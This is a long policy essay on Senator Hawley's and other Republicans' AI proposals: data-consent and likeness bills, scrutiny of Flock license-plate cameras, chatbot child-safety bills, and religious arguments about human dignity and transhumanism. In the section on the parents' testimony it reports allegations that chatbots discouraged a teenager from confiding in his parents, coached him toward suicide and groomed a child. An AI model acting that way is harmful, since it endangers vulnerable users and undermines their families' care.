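Blackburn's NO FAKES Act combines property with privacy by giving every American a federal intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness, and letting them sue over AI-generated imitations. Cruz voted for the bill in committee, but on September 30, 2026 he blocked her attempt to pass it by unanimous consent, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). He worried that it could apply to satire, or to AI-generated videos like those Trump shares. Blackburn replied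 that the bill did not threaten free speech and was aimed at scams that would clearly be illegal offline.

### The terms of the data bill

The *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, addresses both privacy and property in its definition of "covered data." The term includes any information that someone could reasonably link to a specific individual, such as location, browsing history and device numbers, and anything inferred from that information, such as a guess that a shopper is pregnant. It also includes any copyrighted work an individual has created, registered or not. American copyright begins when an author records an original work, so most forum posts and holiday photographs qualify.

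Under the bill, anyone who collects, uses, sells or otherwise exploits an individual's covered data without "express, prior consent" is liable to that individual. These uses specifically include training a commercial generative AI system and generating content that imitates a person's data or substantially derives from it. Consent must be a clear act for the specific use. It does not count if the company got it by deception or made it a condition of a service that does not reasonably need the data. If the data will go to other firms, the company must name each of them in a notice separate from its terms of service, and a link to a privacy policy is not enough.

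The individual could sue in federal or state court and recover actual damages, three times the profit made from the data, or $1,000, whichever is largest. A court could also award punitive damages and lawyers' fees, and order the company to stop. Companies could not use arbitration clauses or class-action waivers to keep these claims out of court. The bill would create no agency; on the ladder of public control, it is a strict liability rule. It would also leave state laws in place and let states go further, consistent with Hawley's and Blackburn's earlier arguments against the moratorium.

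Suppose a retired nurse in Ohio spent ten years answering questions on a public diabetes forum. She wrote 200,000 words, some about her own illness. A developer copies the forum, trains a model on ten trillion words, including the forum's, and sells subscriptions to it. Her posts are covered data because they reveal facts about her and she wrote them. The forum's terms of service may have let it license her posts to others, but she has not consented because she never saw a separate notice naming this developer.

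Her financial loss is probably zero. The bill has no rule for dividing a model's profits among the people whose data went into it. If the developer earned $5 billion and a court divided the money by word count, her share would be $100. Three times that is $300, so she would receive the $1,000 minimum. A developer could ignore one such award, but a million forum members suing together could claim $1 billion.

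She would first have to show that her posts were in the training data, and the bill does not require developers to publish what they used. It also does not say whether it covers training done before it became law. Courts presume that a new statute does not apply to past conduct, so the taking that Hawley described at NatCon might go largely uncompensated.

The bill is also very broad. It applies to every "person" and has no exception for journalism, research or public records, so it would cover a newspaper that reported a senator's travel expenses without his consent. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this, and courts would probably use the First Amendment to narrow the bill. But companies would have little idea what they may do under a law that relies on judges to remove most of its reach. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee in July 2025, and Congress has not enacted it.

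### Fair use and the firms that already have the data

Developers answer the charge of theft by claiming fair use, the doctrine that lets people use copyrighted works without permission for some purposes. To decide whether a use is fair, judges consider its purpose, the nature of the work, how much of the work was taken and the effect on the work's market. Developers argue that a model learns patterns from a book, much as a human reader does, and does not replace the book.

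Federal trial judges gave this argument a mixed reception in 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the piracy claims. In the same week as Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but said that the authors had made the wrong arguments and that training without permission would often be unlawful if a flood of machine-written work damaged the market for the originals. Earlier that year, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Judge Stephanos Bibas had rejected fair use for a company that used a competitor's legal summaries to build a search tool, though that tool did not generate text. These rulings do not bind other judges. They lend some support to training on lawfully acquired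 works and very little to piracy, so Hawley's word "theft" fits the piracy much better than the training.

The data bill would make much of this irrelevant. Fair use is a defense to copyright infringement, but the bill creates a separate wrong and names only one defense, consent. A developer could win on fair use and still owe the nurse $1,000. Supporters could say this is the purpose of the bill, since she objects that nobody asked her. A defender of fair use could answer that copyright has always let people learn from published work without asking, and that Congress should not end this by redefining the work as personal data.

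Consent rules may also favor firms that already hold the data. Google and Meta have billions of account holders and can put a request on a screen users see every day. A start-up that trains its models on the open web would have to get consent from millions of people it has no contact with. The bill limits this advantage, because a large platform could not make consent to training a condition of using its e-mail service. But the platform could still ask for consent, and the bill's rules on third parties most burden companies that have to get their data from someone else. A bill aimed at Big Tech could therefore leave the largest companies with fewer competitors. Antitrust enforcement might offset this effect, but it is part of Hawley's broader program and not of the data bill.

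### Hawley and the camera company Flock

The dispute over surveillance escalated in August 2026, when Hawley opened an investigation of Flock Safety, which sells cameras that photograph passing cars and software that lets police search the pictures by license plate or description. According to Hawley, the company has more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states and makes over 20 billion scans a month (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns*, 2026). Nearly all of those scans show people who have done nothing wrong.

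Hawley's letter to Flock cited examples of misuse and error. Prosecutors in Milwaukee charged an officer with looking up his girlfriend's plate 124 times, and a private citizen, not the company's audit system, had noticed the searches. Los Angeles police ended their contract after an audit found that in two months officers had stopped 161 cars wrongly flagged as stolen. A police department in California found that 71 percent of its alerts were wrong. These cases come from a few departments and don't show how often the system fails nationally. Axios reported that Hawley asked Flock for every known or suspected misuse since 2021, along with its contracts, revenue sources and investors. The company promised to answer him directly and to explain its safeguards and how police use the cameras to solve crimes and find missing people.

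Hawley (2026) made the historical argument in *Hawley Op-Ed*, written for The Daily Wire. In 1761 the Boston lawyer James Otis challenged writs of assistance, which let customs officers search almost anywhere for smuggled goods. Otis accepted that officers must sometimes search, but objected to a power with no rules limiting it. Hawley similarly wants police to have cameras, but objects that Congress has written no rules for the data they collect. He doesn't claim that Flock broke the law. He argues that the company's internal policies are in practice the only protection, and that its next chief executive could change them. He also relies on the Supreme Court's view that people can expect privacy in a comprehensive record of their movements, an apparent reference to *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned phone location data.

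Hawley applies the accountability argument almost unchanged to Flock, which is not a frontier AI developer. Local voters do have some control, since elected officials oversee most police departments, and several departments canceled their contracts after finding abuse. But a town that cancels can't stop cameras elsewhere from recording its residents.

In September Hawley extended the inquiry to three more companies, Motorola Solutions, Verkada and Axon, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation into Surveillance Cameras, Warns Flock Competitors* (2026). He invited all four chief executives to a hearing on September 23, but none testified. Verkada said it has no national network and customers see only their own data. Lindsey Isaacs, a Florida woman, told the senators she was wrongly accused of causing a fatal crash because of a picture of her car taken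 far from the scene, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026). A lawyer from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, proposed requiring officials to get a warrant for most searches of past location data. House Republicans have proposed stronger measures. Tim Burchett of Tennessee would ban federal agencies from buying or running such tracking systems, and Thomas Massie of Kentucky would cut off federal money for the cameras, except for tolls and border security.

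The data bill would go further than any of these, though its sponsors may not have intended that. A picture of a license plate is information that someone can link to an individual, and drivers don't consent to roadside cameras. Under the bill's wording, every driver could sue Flock, even over a search that found a kidnapped child.

### The parents' testimony

In September 2025 Hawley's subcommittee heard from parents who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths. Adam Raine, 16, had started using ChatGPT for homework and over several months came to confide in it. His parents allege that it discouraged him from telling them he was struggling and coached him toward suicide. OpenAI has denied responsibility in court and says that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help. Megan Garcia testified about her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide after using Character.AI, a service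 that lets people talk to invented characters. According to K-12 Dive, she said that chatbots had manipulated and sexually groomed him, and that the company had designed them to keep children engaged by "supplanting the actual human relationships in his life".

A month before the hearing, reporters obtained an internal Meta document on what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed "sensual" conversations with minors. In *Hawley Op-Ed*, an essay for The Free Press, Hawley (2026) claims that Meta allowed them in order to promote engagement. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said that the passages were mistakes and removed them. The document matters to the populist case in a way that the lawsuits do not, because it was a written policy. It shows, without anyone having to settle what caused a death, that a company had drawn up rules for how its chatbots could talk to children,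 which parents learned of only through a leak.

Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act later in September 2025. It would treat an AI system as a product, so that an injured person could sue the developer for a defective design or a failure to warn. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Garcia's suit against Character.AI proceed partly on the basis that its software was a product, but other judges may rule differently, and the act would settle the question by statute. Hawley has since proposed making companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

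### The GUARD Act

Liability compensates families after the harm, whereas Hawley's GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would keep minors away from one kind of product altogether. The first version required everyone who used any AI chatbot to open an account and prove their age. The Judiciary Committee's text, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), requires age checks only for "AI companions". It defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and that also shows lasting affection, responds to the user's emotional disclosures, or presents itself as a character or sentient being.

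A company that offers an AI companion would have to freeze existing accounts on the day the law took effect and reopen each one only after verifying that the user was an adult. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. The company could rely on a government identity document, or on age information from a bank, an app store or the maker of the phone's operating system. It would have to turn away anyone under 18, even with a parent's permission.

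The bill would also require every chatbot to disclose at the start of a conversation that it is not human, and bar it from posing as a licensed therapist, doctor or lawyer. It would be a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to suicide, self-harm or violence. Fines could reach $250,000 per offense, up from $100,000 in the first version. State laws that protect users at least as well would remain in force.

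Whether the age checks cover ChatGPT depends on how a companion is defined. ChatGPT is sold as a general assistant, and Adam Raine first used it as one. If a developer could argue that its product simulates no relationship, the age checks would not apply, and parents in the Raines' position would have to rely on the criminal provisions, which set a harder test of knowledge or recklessness. A broad reading would cover ChatGPT whenever users confide in it, and most large chatbots would then need to check ages.

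The committee approved the bill on April 30, 2026 by 22 votes to 0. Hawley said it had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry", as quoted in Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, and he pressed Thune for a vote of the full Senate. The Senate had not scheduled one by early May, according to PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026). The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since May 11, and it had not become law by September 30, when Cruz described the Take It Down Act as the only major AI bill this Congress had enacted. It will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027. Hawley takes the delay as proof of the companies' power, and it may be, but the Senate often leaves bills waiting after a unanimous committee vote, and senators had rival children's bills to consider.

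### Parental authority

Although Cruz led the effort to block state AI laws and generally opposes regulating the industry, he sponsored one of the rival bills, the CHATBOT Act, which would require parental consent before a teenager could open a chatbot account. Companies would also have to offer family accounts that let parents see how their children use the service, and to notify parents if a child appeared suicidal. Cruz said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* that he wanted to "put parents in charge". The committee approved the CHATBOT Act by voice vote on August 5, 2026, the same day it backed Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act, as Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. The House had already passed its own package, and Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*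 (2026) identified the competing Senate measure as an obstacle.

Conservatives usually oppose such rules because they think adults can judge a product for themselves and officials judge it worse. Neither reason applies well to a child. The law already keeps alcohol and pornography from minors, and few conservatives regard that as an attack on free enterprise. Many also hold that parents' authority over children comes before the state's, so a company that talks to a child in private is intruding on the parents' authority. On this view, a law that stops the company restores a power parents already had. The Raines allege that a machine advised their son to keep his parents out, and that secrecy makes the allegation especially damaging here.

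The argument has a basis in law. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that freedom of speech, as the founders understood it, includes no right to speak to minors without going through their parents.

Parental authority supports Cruz's bill better than Hawley's, however. The GUARD Act overrides a mother who thinks a companion would help her shy 17-year-old, while the CHATBOT Act leaves the decision to her. Mullin (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected even to the CHATBOT Act in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. Hawley could reply that parents can't supervise a product designed to win a child's trust in private, any more than they can supervise a bar. That is a reasonable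 answer for the worst products, but it relies on a judgment about danger more than on parental authority.

Civil liberties groups also call the GUARD Act's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. In *Brown*, the majority rejected Thomas's view and held that minors have speech rights of their own. Supporters of age checks can cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify ages. But that law covered material that states may already keep from minors. The GUARD Act would bar a 16-year-old from talking to an affectionate cartoon character that never mentions sex, which looks more like California's law than Texas's. The Act's ban on sexual content for minors is easier to defend.

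Ambrose (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that legislators are copying methods that already failed on social media, including age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Populists distrust this kind of advice because companies have an interest in mild rules, though that interest doesn't make the objection to age checks wrong. McQue (2026) found in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to word state rules so that some of their key products would be exempt.

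A company has to check everyone to find the minors, so adults who want an AI companion must give up their anonymity and prove their age to a private firm. The bill requires the firm to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it, delete it when it is no longer needed and share it with nobody. A leak could still expose who had been confiding in an AI companion. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote the data bill because companies hold too much personal information, but here they would require companies to collect more.

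## The religious argument: human dignity, dominion and transhumanism, from September 2025

Hawley defended his bills on data and children mainly with familiar legal ideas about property, privacy and parents. In his speech at NatCon on September 4, 2025, he also gave a religious reason for controlling the AI companies. He opened with the epic of Gilgamesh, a Mesopotamian king who searches for a plant that restores youth, finds it and loses it to a serpent. Hawley took the story to mean that human dignity is bound up with human frailty. He said people are "creatures, not deities" and accused the leaders of Silicon Valley of wanting to be gods.

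### Hawley's case against transhumanism

Hawley didn't think money alone could explain the "religious fervor" of AI's loudest advocates. He said many of them quietly believe AI will reinvent human existence, and he traced this belief to Julian Huxley, an English biologist and eugenicist who promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Religious conservatives had opposed the idea long before ChatGPT. *The Trouble With Transhumanism*, published in First Things in 2011, accused transhumanists of wanting to move reproduction into the laboratory and destroy "human exceptionalism", the belief that humans have a special moral status.

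According to Hawley, America rests on the worth and the liberty of the common man, and the AI race threatens both. He argued that transhumanists want to overcome the limits that ordinary people share. In his view, a future in which minds live in computers has no place for farmers, assembly-line workers and builders, who make their living with their bodies. Transhumanists who despise human weakness, he reasoned, come to despise the people who have it. He said AI also threatens liberty because it would move more power from the public to the companies, as smartphones and social media already had. If AI "proceeds undirected", he warned, the country will face a new caste system in which "genetically modified" people rule the rest.

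He ended with the religious premise that connects these claims to politics. Because there is only one God, he said, "we allow no man or class of men to rule over us". *ICYMI* (2025), from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, also reproduces this passage. On this view, self-government follows from monotheism, since anyone who claims a permanent right to rule others is claiming God's place.

The warning about a caste system is the weakest part of the speech. Such a system would require parents or governments to alter embryos, and gene editing is a different technology from a language model, even if AI helps biologists do it. Hawley asked for jobs reserved for humans, rights over data, government inspection of frontier systems, protection for children and freedom for the states to legislate. None of these proposals covers genetic engineering, and they address his complaint about the companies'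 power much better than his fear of a genetic elite.

His use of Huxley is also selective. Hawley quoted the remark that the universe is becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings", and took it to mean that a chosen few would direct evolution. In Huxley's *Transhumanism* (2015 reprint), the remark means that only a few people had so far grasped the history of the universe. Huxley also wrote that the species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". He wanted to bring out the abilities of the "ordinary man and woman", and was glad that poor people had begun to believe that nobody need be underfed or chronically ill. He did not mention computers or living forever in the essay, and defined transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself".

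Hawley had a stronger case when he objected to Huxley's demand for "quality of people, not mere quantity". Huxley wanted a policy to curb population growth, and he was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. A eugenicist has to decide which people are worth producing, and Hawley fears an elite will make that decision. But Huxley's essay is from 1957, so it can't show what AI developers believe now.

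Other speakers at the conference were harsher. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute said "there is no such thing as a transhuman conservatism", and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller called AI developers "apostates to our faith". Littlejohn, who reported both remarks in WORLD, tried to distinguish denouncing the technology from denouncing an ideology, as Hawley did, or a business model, as the AI entrepreneur Tim Estes did. He thought people could still steer AI and had to decide where through politics. Someone who agrees with him can support rules for AI instead of the ban that would follow from thinking the technology itself is impious.

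### Winthrop's covenant and ordered liberty

Nine months after condemning the sins of Silicon Valley, Hawley wrote about the duties of Americans in *The American Covenant's Answer to AI* (Hawley, 2026). The essay dates the birth of America to 1630, when, as Hawley tells it, John Winthrop's Puritans swore a covenant, a solemn promise made before God, aboard the ship *Arbella*. In his account, they promised to serve God and to live by free consent under his laws.

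The essay depends on Winthrop's distinction between two kinds of liberty. The first is the freedom to do whatever one pleases, which in practice lets the strong oppress the weak. Winthrop thought this freedom made people worse than animals. He defended the second kind, a liberty "to that only which is good, just, and honest". Later writers called this ordered liberty, meaning freedom within moral and legal limits. In Hawley's terms, a company that demands the freedom to build whatever it can sell is asking for license, which is the first kind of liberty.

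Hawley rejects the view, which he attributes particularly to his own party, that free markets alone built American prosperity. He argues that Americans have repeatedly shaped their economy to fit their morals, citing the Homestead Act of 1862, under which Lincoln offered settlers 160 acres of public land. His other examples include Samuel Gompers's campaign for the eight-hour day and the social insurance programs of the twentieth century, according to Engineering Ethics Blog's *The GUARD Act and Recovering Covenant Economics* (2026). Hawley calls this tradition "covenant economics" and contrasts it with the Progressive Era's faith in government by experts. He thinks the governing elite and the owners of Silicon Valley have largely become one class.

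He had tried out the argument at a gala of American Compass, a conservative economic policy group, telling Republicans that they could be "the party of the boardroom" or "the party of the covenant", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026). He said there that AI, left to itself, "will choose the appetite". Software has no desires of its own, and he was more careful in the essay, where he wrote that a tool so powerful "can serve liberty or license". Stonestreet and Padgett quoted that passage with approval in *Josh Hawley, AI, and the Public Good*, written for the Colson Center, an evangelical organization. They took it as a reason for Christians to regulate themselves and their families as well as companies.

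Winthrop is an awkward source for a populist to cite. As Engineering Ethics Blog notes, people disagree about whether his shipboard sermon was a covenant that everyone accepted or only a statement of hopes. The sermon begins with the claim that God has arranged for some people to be rich and powerful and others to be poor and in subjection. Winthrop made the remarks on liberty fifteen years later, after he was acquitted of exceeding his powers as a magistrate. In them he told the colonists to obey the officials they had elected, though only male church members could vote. His words therefore support the idea that liberty has moral limits and, to some extent, that rulers need consent, but not the equality that Hawley finds in them. Hawley could answer that later Americans widened the promise, since he holds that every generation must swear it again.

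The attack on experts also creates a practical problem, because a government office that tests AI models would need specialists whose work voters could not easily check. Hawley's covenant economics fits lawsuits, which ordinary jurors can decide, better than it fits the licensing body he proposed in 2023.

### The argument from dominion

Both texts draw on a teaching from the first chapter of Genesis. Christians who apply it to AI rarely spell out every step, but the full argument is roughly as follows.

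1. God makes human beings, and no other creature, in his own image (Genesis 1:26–27).
2. He gives them dominion over the earth and its animals (Genesis 1:26 and 1:28). He gives it to "them", male and female, and not to a king or a class.
3. Dominion is a charge. Those who hold it must judge how to use what God has made, and they answer to him for the result.
4. People may share out the work by appointing officials or building tools, as long as they can still correct or dismiss whatever acts for them.
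5. A machine does not bear God's image and cannot answer to him. People who hand their judgment to machines they can't overrule have given up their charge.
6. The few men who own the machines do bear God's image, but no more than anyone else does. If they decide for everyone without consent, they take a charge that God laid on everyone.
7. The public must therefore keep the power to direct AI and to stop it.

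Superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work, makes it urgent to say what human worth rests on. If worth came from intelligence, a more intelligent machine would have a better claim to rule, and clever people would already have a better claim than others. The religious argument bases human worth on the image of God, a status that every human being, including an infant or a person with dementia, has regardless of ability and that no machine can earn by passing tests.

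The political conclusions drawn from dominion are harder to defend. Genesis 1 gives humans dominion over fish, birds, cattle and the earth, but it contains no plan of government. The ideas that authority needs consent and that people may dismiss those who act for them come from later political and religious thought. The argument is also narrower than it may seem, because it applies only to systems that nobody can correct or that only their owner can. A hospital that uses software to read X-rays, for example, has not given up human judgment if a doctor can overrule the software.

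Christians also disagree about what dominion means, and some understand it as mastery. God tells the first humans to "subdue" the earth, and Francis Bacon argued in 1620 that science could recover part of the dominion humanity lost at the Fall. On that reading, AI is another tool of human rule, and Christians have a reason to build it. Frederick came close to this view in a speech at the 2024 NatCon that described human beings bending the machines to their will.

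Others understand dominion as stewardship, the management of property that belongs to someone else. In Genesis 2:15 God puts the man in the garden to work it and keep it, and Pope Francis, in his 2015 encyclical *Laudato Si'*, denied that dominion is a license to exploit the earth. A steward must consider what the owner would approve of and how decisions affect everyone else who depends on the estate. This reading usually favors limits on AI, but in Jesus's parable of the talents, the master condemns the servant who buries his money instead of putting it to use. A developer could fairly say that a steward who leaves a cure undiscovered has done the same. The theme isn't limited to one party, since Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a Democrat, has used it too.

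### Lewis on power over nature

An essay in The New Atlantis describes how the modern wish to master nature came to include human beings, who are part of nature and so could become objects to manipulate. C.S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, made the classic version of this point in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is power that some people exercise over others, with nature as the instrument. His examples were aircraft, radio and contraception. An individual can use an aircraft only if its owners allow it, and may be bombed by one. Radio makes people targets of propaganda. Contraception gives the living power over later generations, who have no say in whether they will exist.

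He then imagined a last stage in which a few planners, whom he called the Conditioners, could shape human minds however they liked. They would regard inherited morality as one more thing to engineer, which would leave only their own impulses to guide them. The conquest of nature would end with everyone subject to a few people's appetites. The nearest modern parallel is a developer that decides which values to train into a model that millions of people consult about their lives.

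Populists can draw on Lewis for their diagnosis more easily than for their remedy, because he doubted that public control would solve the problem. He granted that public ownership of factories and public control of research might change the picture, but he expected majorities to gain the power over minorities and, in practice, a government to gain it over its people. A populist can reply that voters can at least remove a government, but this reply holds only while voters can judge the government by standards it has not taught them. A state that controlled the most persuasive AI models would be well placed to shape those standards.

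### What the churches ask for

Evangelical leaders wrote about AI well before Hawley's speech. In 2019 the policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, which dozens of evangelical leaders signed. The signers held that no one should use technology to usurp the dominion and stewardship God gave to humanity alone, and that people cannot pass their moral responsibility to a machine. They wanted the public to help shape AI policy rather than leave the decisions to developers or governments. Their position is close to the argument from dominion, but they distrusted the state more than some populists now do.

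In June 2023, delegates to the convention's annual meeting adopted a resolution on AI. They asked leaders in government and industry to develop, regulate and use AI with great care, and to put human dignity at the center of any rules. They recommended hope rather than fear or uncritical enthusiasm. The resolution doesn't bind individual churches, and it did not endorse a bill or an agency.

In May 2025, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez took a more definite position in an open letter to Trump. They wanted the country to develop AI quickly for medicine and other practical problems, but not to build autonomous machines smarter than humans that nobody knows how to control. They asked for a body to advise the government on what AI should do as well as what it can do. A year later, more than 30 pastors signed the letter asking the White House for mandatory vetting of powerful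 models, as Maginnis reported. Their signatures do not commit their denominations.

In January 2025, under Pope Francis, the Vatican published a doctrinal note on AI. *Antiqua et Nova* describes technology as part of humanity's collaboration with God in creation, and warns about the concentration of power over AI in a few companies. Leo XIV, who became pope that May, said he chose his name partly in reference to Leo XIII, who had defended workers during the industrial revolution. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Encyclicals are among the most authoritative documents a pope writes.

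Leo XIV spoke about AI again on October 30, 2026, in his address to a meeting promoted by the Pontifical Academy for Life (2026). He offered the scientists there five considerations for the future of AI, by the count in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. He warned against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, and he wanted decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight. The headline of InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) gave the reason that machines are instruments, not persons. He also said that the humans who develop an AI agent must clearly bear responsibility for what it does, according to AFP's Japanese-language report (2026).

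Legal personhood is a practical matter because a legal person can own property, sign contracts and be taken to court, as corporations already can. If an AI agent had this status, a developer could blame the agent for a fraud and leave the victims to sue a program with no money. Hawley said at NatCon that only humans should enter into contracts or act as legal agents. Utah's rule against blaming the AI for deceiving consumers applied the same idea on a small scale.

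The pope and the national conservatives disagree about who should govern AI. Leo said the "most urgent" challenge is to find international institutions that can put ethical principles into practice, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). The national conservatives' statement of principles opposes transferring the authority of elected governments to supranational bodies. Their disagreement is theological as well as political. Hawley defends "Americanism" and a covenant that made one nation, whereas in Genesis God makes all of humanity in his image. A Catholic who follows that teaching has to worry about a Kenyan data worker or a Chinese user as much as about a trucker in Missouri. Hawley can accept this and still say that an American senator's first duty is to his own voters, but that priority would come from his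 office rather than from the teaching that all people are made in God's image.

The churches also take a different tone from the politicians. The Southern Baptists and the Vatican treat invention as a good use of human gifts and ask people to use it honestly, whereas Bovard said at NatCon that transhumanism was a threat "straight from the mephitic boardrooms of hell".

### From theology to law

Believers who agree that every person bears God's image can still disagree about pre-release approval. Anyone who bases the rule on the doctrine also has to show that releasing a model can endanger people or take important decisions away from them, that a government office would judge the danger better than the developer, and that citizens could control the office. Scripture does not settle these points. Christian teaching about sin applies to officials as much as to executives, and even a sympathetic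 writer such as Maginnis warns against state power.

The theology most strongly supports rules that keep a human being answerable. A ban on legal personhood for AI follows from it fairly directly, and so do a requirement that a named officer decide whether to use lethal force and the right to human review that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023. The theology also supports liability, which makes the people who built a system answer for it. Justifying licensing or public ownership requires much more argument about how well governments perform.

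Some of Hawley's proposals go beyond what the doctrine can support. In the version of the speech recorded in *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists’ Contempt for Common People* (Adams, 2025), he said, "Only humans ought to drive cars and trucks". But a person who chooses a destination and lets a machine steer has not given up any serious moral judgment. If driverless trucks killed fewer people, the equal worth of every human life would be a reason to allow them. Hawley may have a good case for protecting drivers' livelihoods, but it's an argument about work and doesn't follow from the doctrine.

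### How many AI developers are transhumanists

*The Severe Downsides of 'Transhumanism' Paranoia*, published later that month in The American Conservative, was the sharpest conservative criticism. It calls transhumanism a fringe notion that gives Hawley a frightening enemy, as communism did for an earlier generation, and helps him promote measures that favor unions. The article argues that the anti-ageing routines of rich men such as Bryan Johnson are bizarre but mostly harmless, and that Trump's voters care about immigration and left-wing cultural politics. It also argues that limits on automation would prolong the demand for migrant labor and help China move ahead. The article accepts Hawley's proposals on data security and children, and mainly attacks his reasons and his economics.

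Transhumanist ideas are less marginal among industry leaders than this suggests. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2017 that humans would be "the first species ever to design our own descendants", and later invested in a company that aims to extend healthy life. Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly so that humans could merge with AI. When a New York Times columnist asked Thiel in June 2025 whether he wanted the human race to endure, he hesitated before saying yes. The link between AI and transhumanism also has an intellectual history. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes a transhumanist belief in progress toward a superintelligent civilization in which human intelligence yields to "a nonhuman destiny".

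The views of a few prominent men don't show how common the creed is among the tech class, however, and Hawley offered no evidence for his claim that "untold numbers" of them share it. Many people who work on AI want to solve technical problems, earn a good salary or cure a particular disease. Hawley partly guarded against this objection by saying that AI serves transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". This makes his argument harder to refute, but it also makes transhumanism less important to it. If the danger comes from AI's effects on power and work, a company run by devout Christians could be just as dangerous.

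### Religion and invention

Religious people have often welcomed new technology, and most Christians use medicine without thinking it insults God. Some religious people welcome transhumanism itself. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Julian Huxley* presents the process Huxley described as a way of taking part in God's creative work. Few Mormons belong to the association, but its view shows that belief in a creator does not by itself lead to Hawley's conclusion.

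Hawley has also called for more ambitious technology. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Luddite's lament*, recalled that in 2019 the senator complained in The Wall Street Journal that smartphones had replaced grand projects like the Moon landing, and asked for cures, better transport and travel to the stars. Pethokoukis, who writes in favor of economic growth, pointed out that American companies had since revived spaceflight, developed a pandemic vaccine and built AI that might help with the rest. He accused Hawley of treating AI as mostly a transhumanist plot by the elite.

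The word "plot" is unfair, because Hawley had allowed that some developers don't share the ideology and had said that AI could make workers more productive. The charge of inconsistency is stronger, because in 2019 Hawley wanted Americans to dream of curing diseases, but at NatCon he listed "curing every known disease" alongside living to the twenty-fifth century as transhumanist fantasies.

A common reply distinguishes healing from enhancement. On this view, a doctor who restores a patient's sight serves human nature as it is, while an engineer who tries to abolish death is trying to replace it. The distinction is clear in extreme cases but doubtful in between. A vaccine, for example, gives a healthy child a resistance the child did not have before. Bovard defined transhumanism as the belief that technology can take human capacities "beyond current human limitations", which would cover anyone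 who thinks a telescope improves on human eyesight. Hawley's critics can accept that a line exists and still object that he hasn't drawn it, as a legislator would have to do to use it in a statute.

### Religious reasons in a plural state

Unbelievers have to obey the law too, and they may object to a rule justified only by the belief that God made human beings in his image. Likewise, a Muslim, a Hindu or an atheist has no reason to feel bound by a promise that Puritans made in 1630. The philosopher John Rawls argued that when citizens settle basic political questions, they owe one another reasons that all of them could reasonably accept.

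Conservatives have long answered that a politics without religious reasons is not neutral, because it privileges people who have none. Richard John Neuhaus, who founded *First Things*, made this argument in *The Naked Public Square* (1984). Hawley can add that Americans justified their independence by appealing to the Creator, and that abolitionists and civil rights leaders argued from scripture. The Constitution doesn't forbid a law just because it agrees with a religious teaching. In *McGowan v. Maryland* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld Sunday closing laws with plainly religious origins because they had come to serve the secular purpose of providing a common day of rest.

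Most of the proposals also have secular reasons behind them. *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that companies are "not natural stewards of human flourishing" because of their incentives, and recommends age checks, parental oversight and antitrust enforcement. Neither that claim nor the accountability argument about state laws depends on theology. Rawls came to accept religious arguments in politics as long as their supporters also offered secular reasons in due course.

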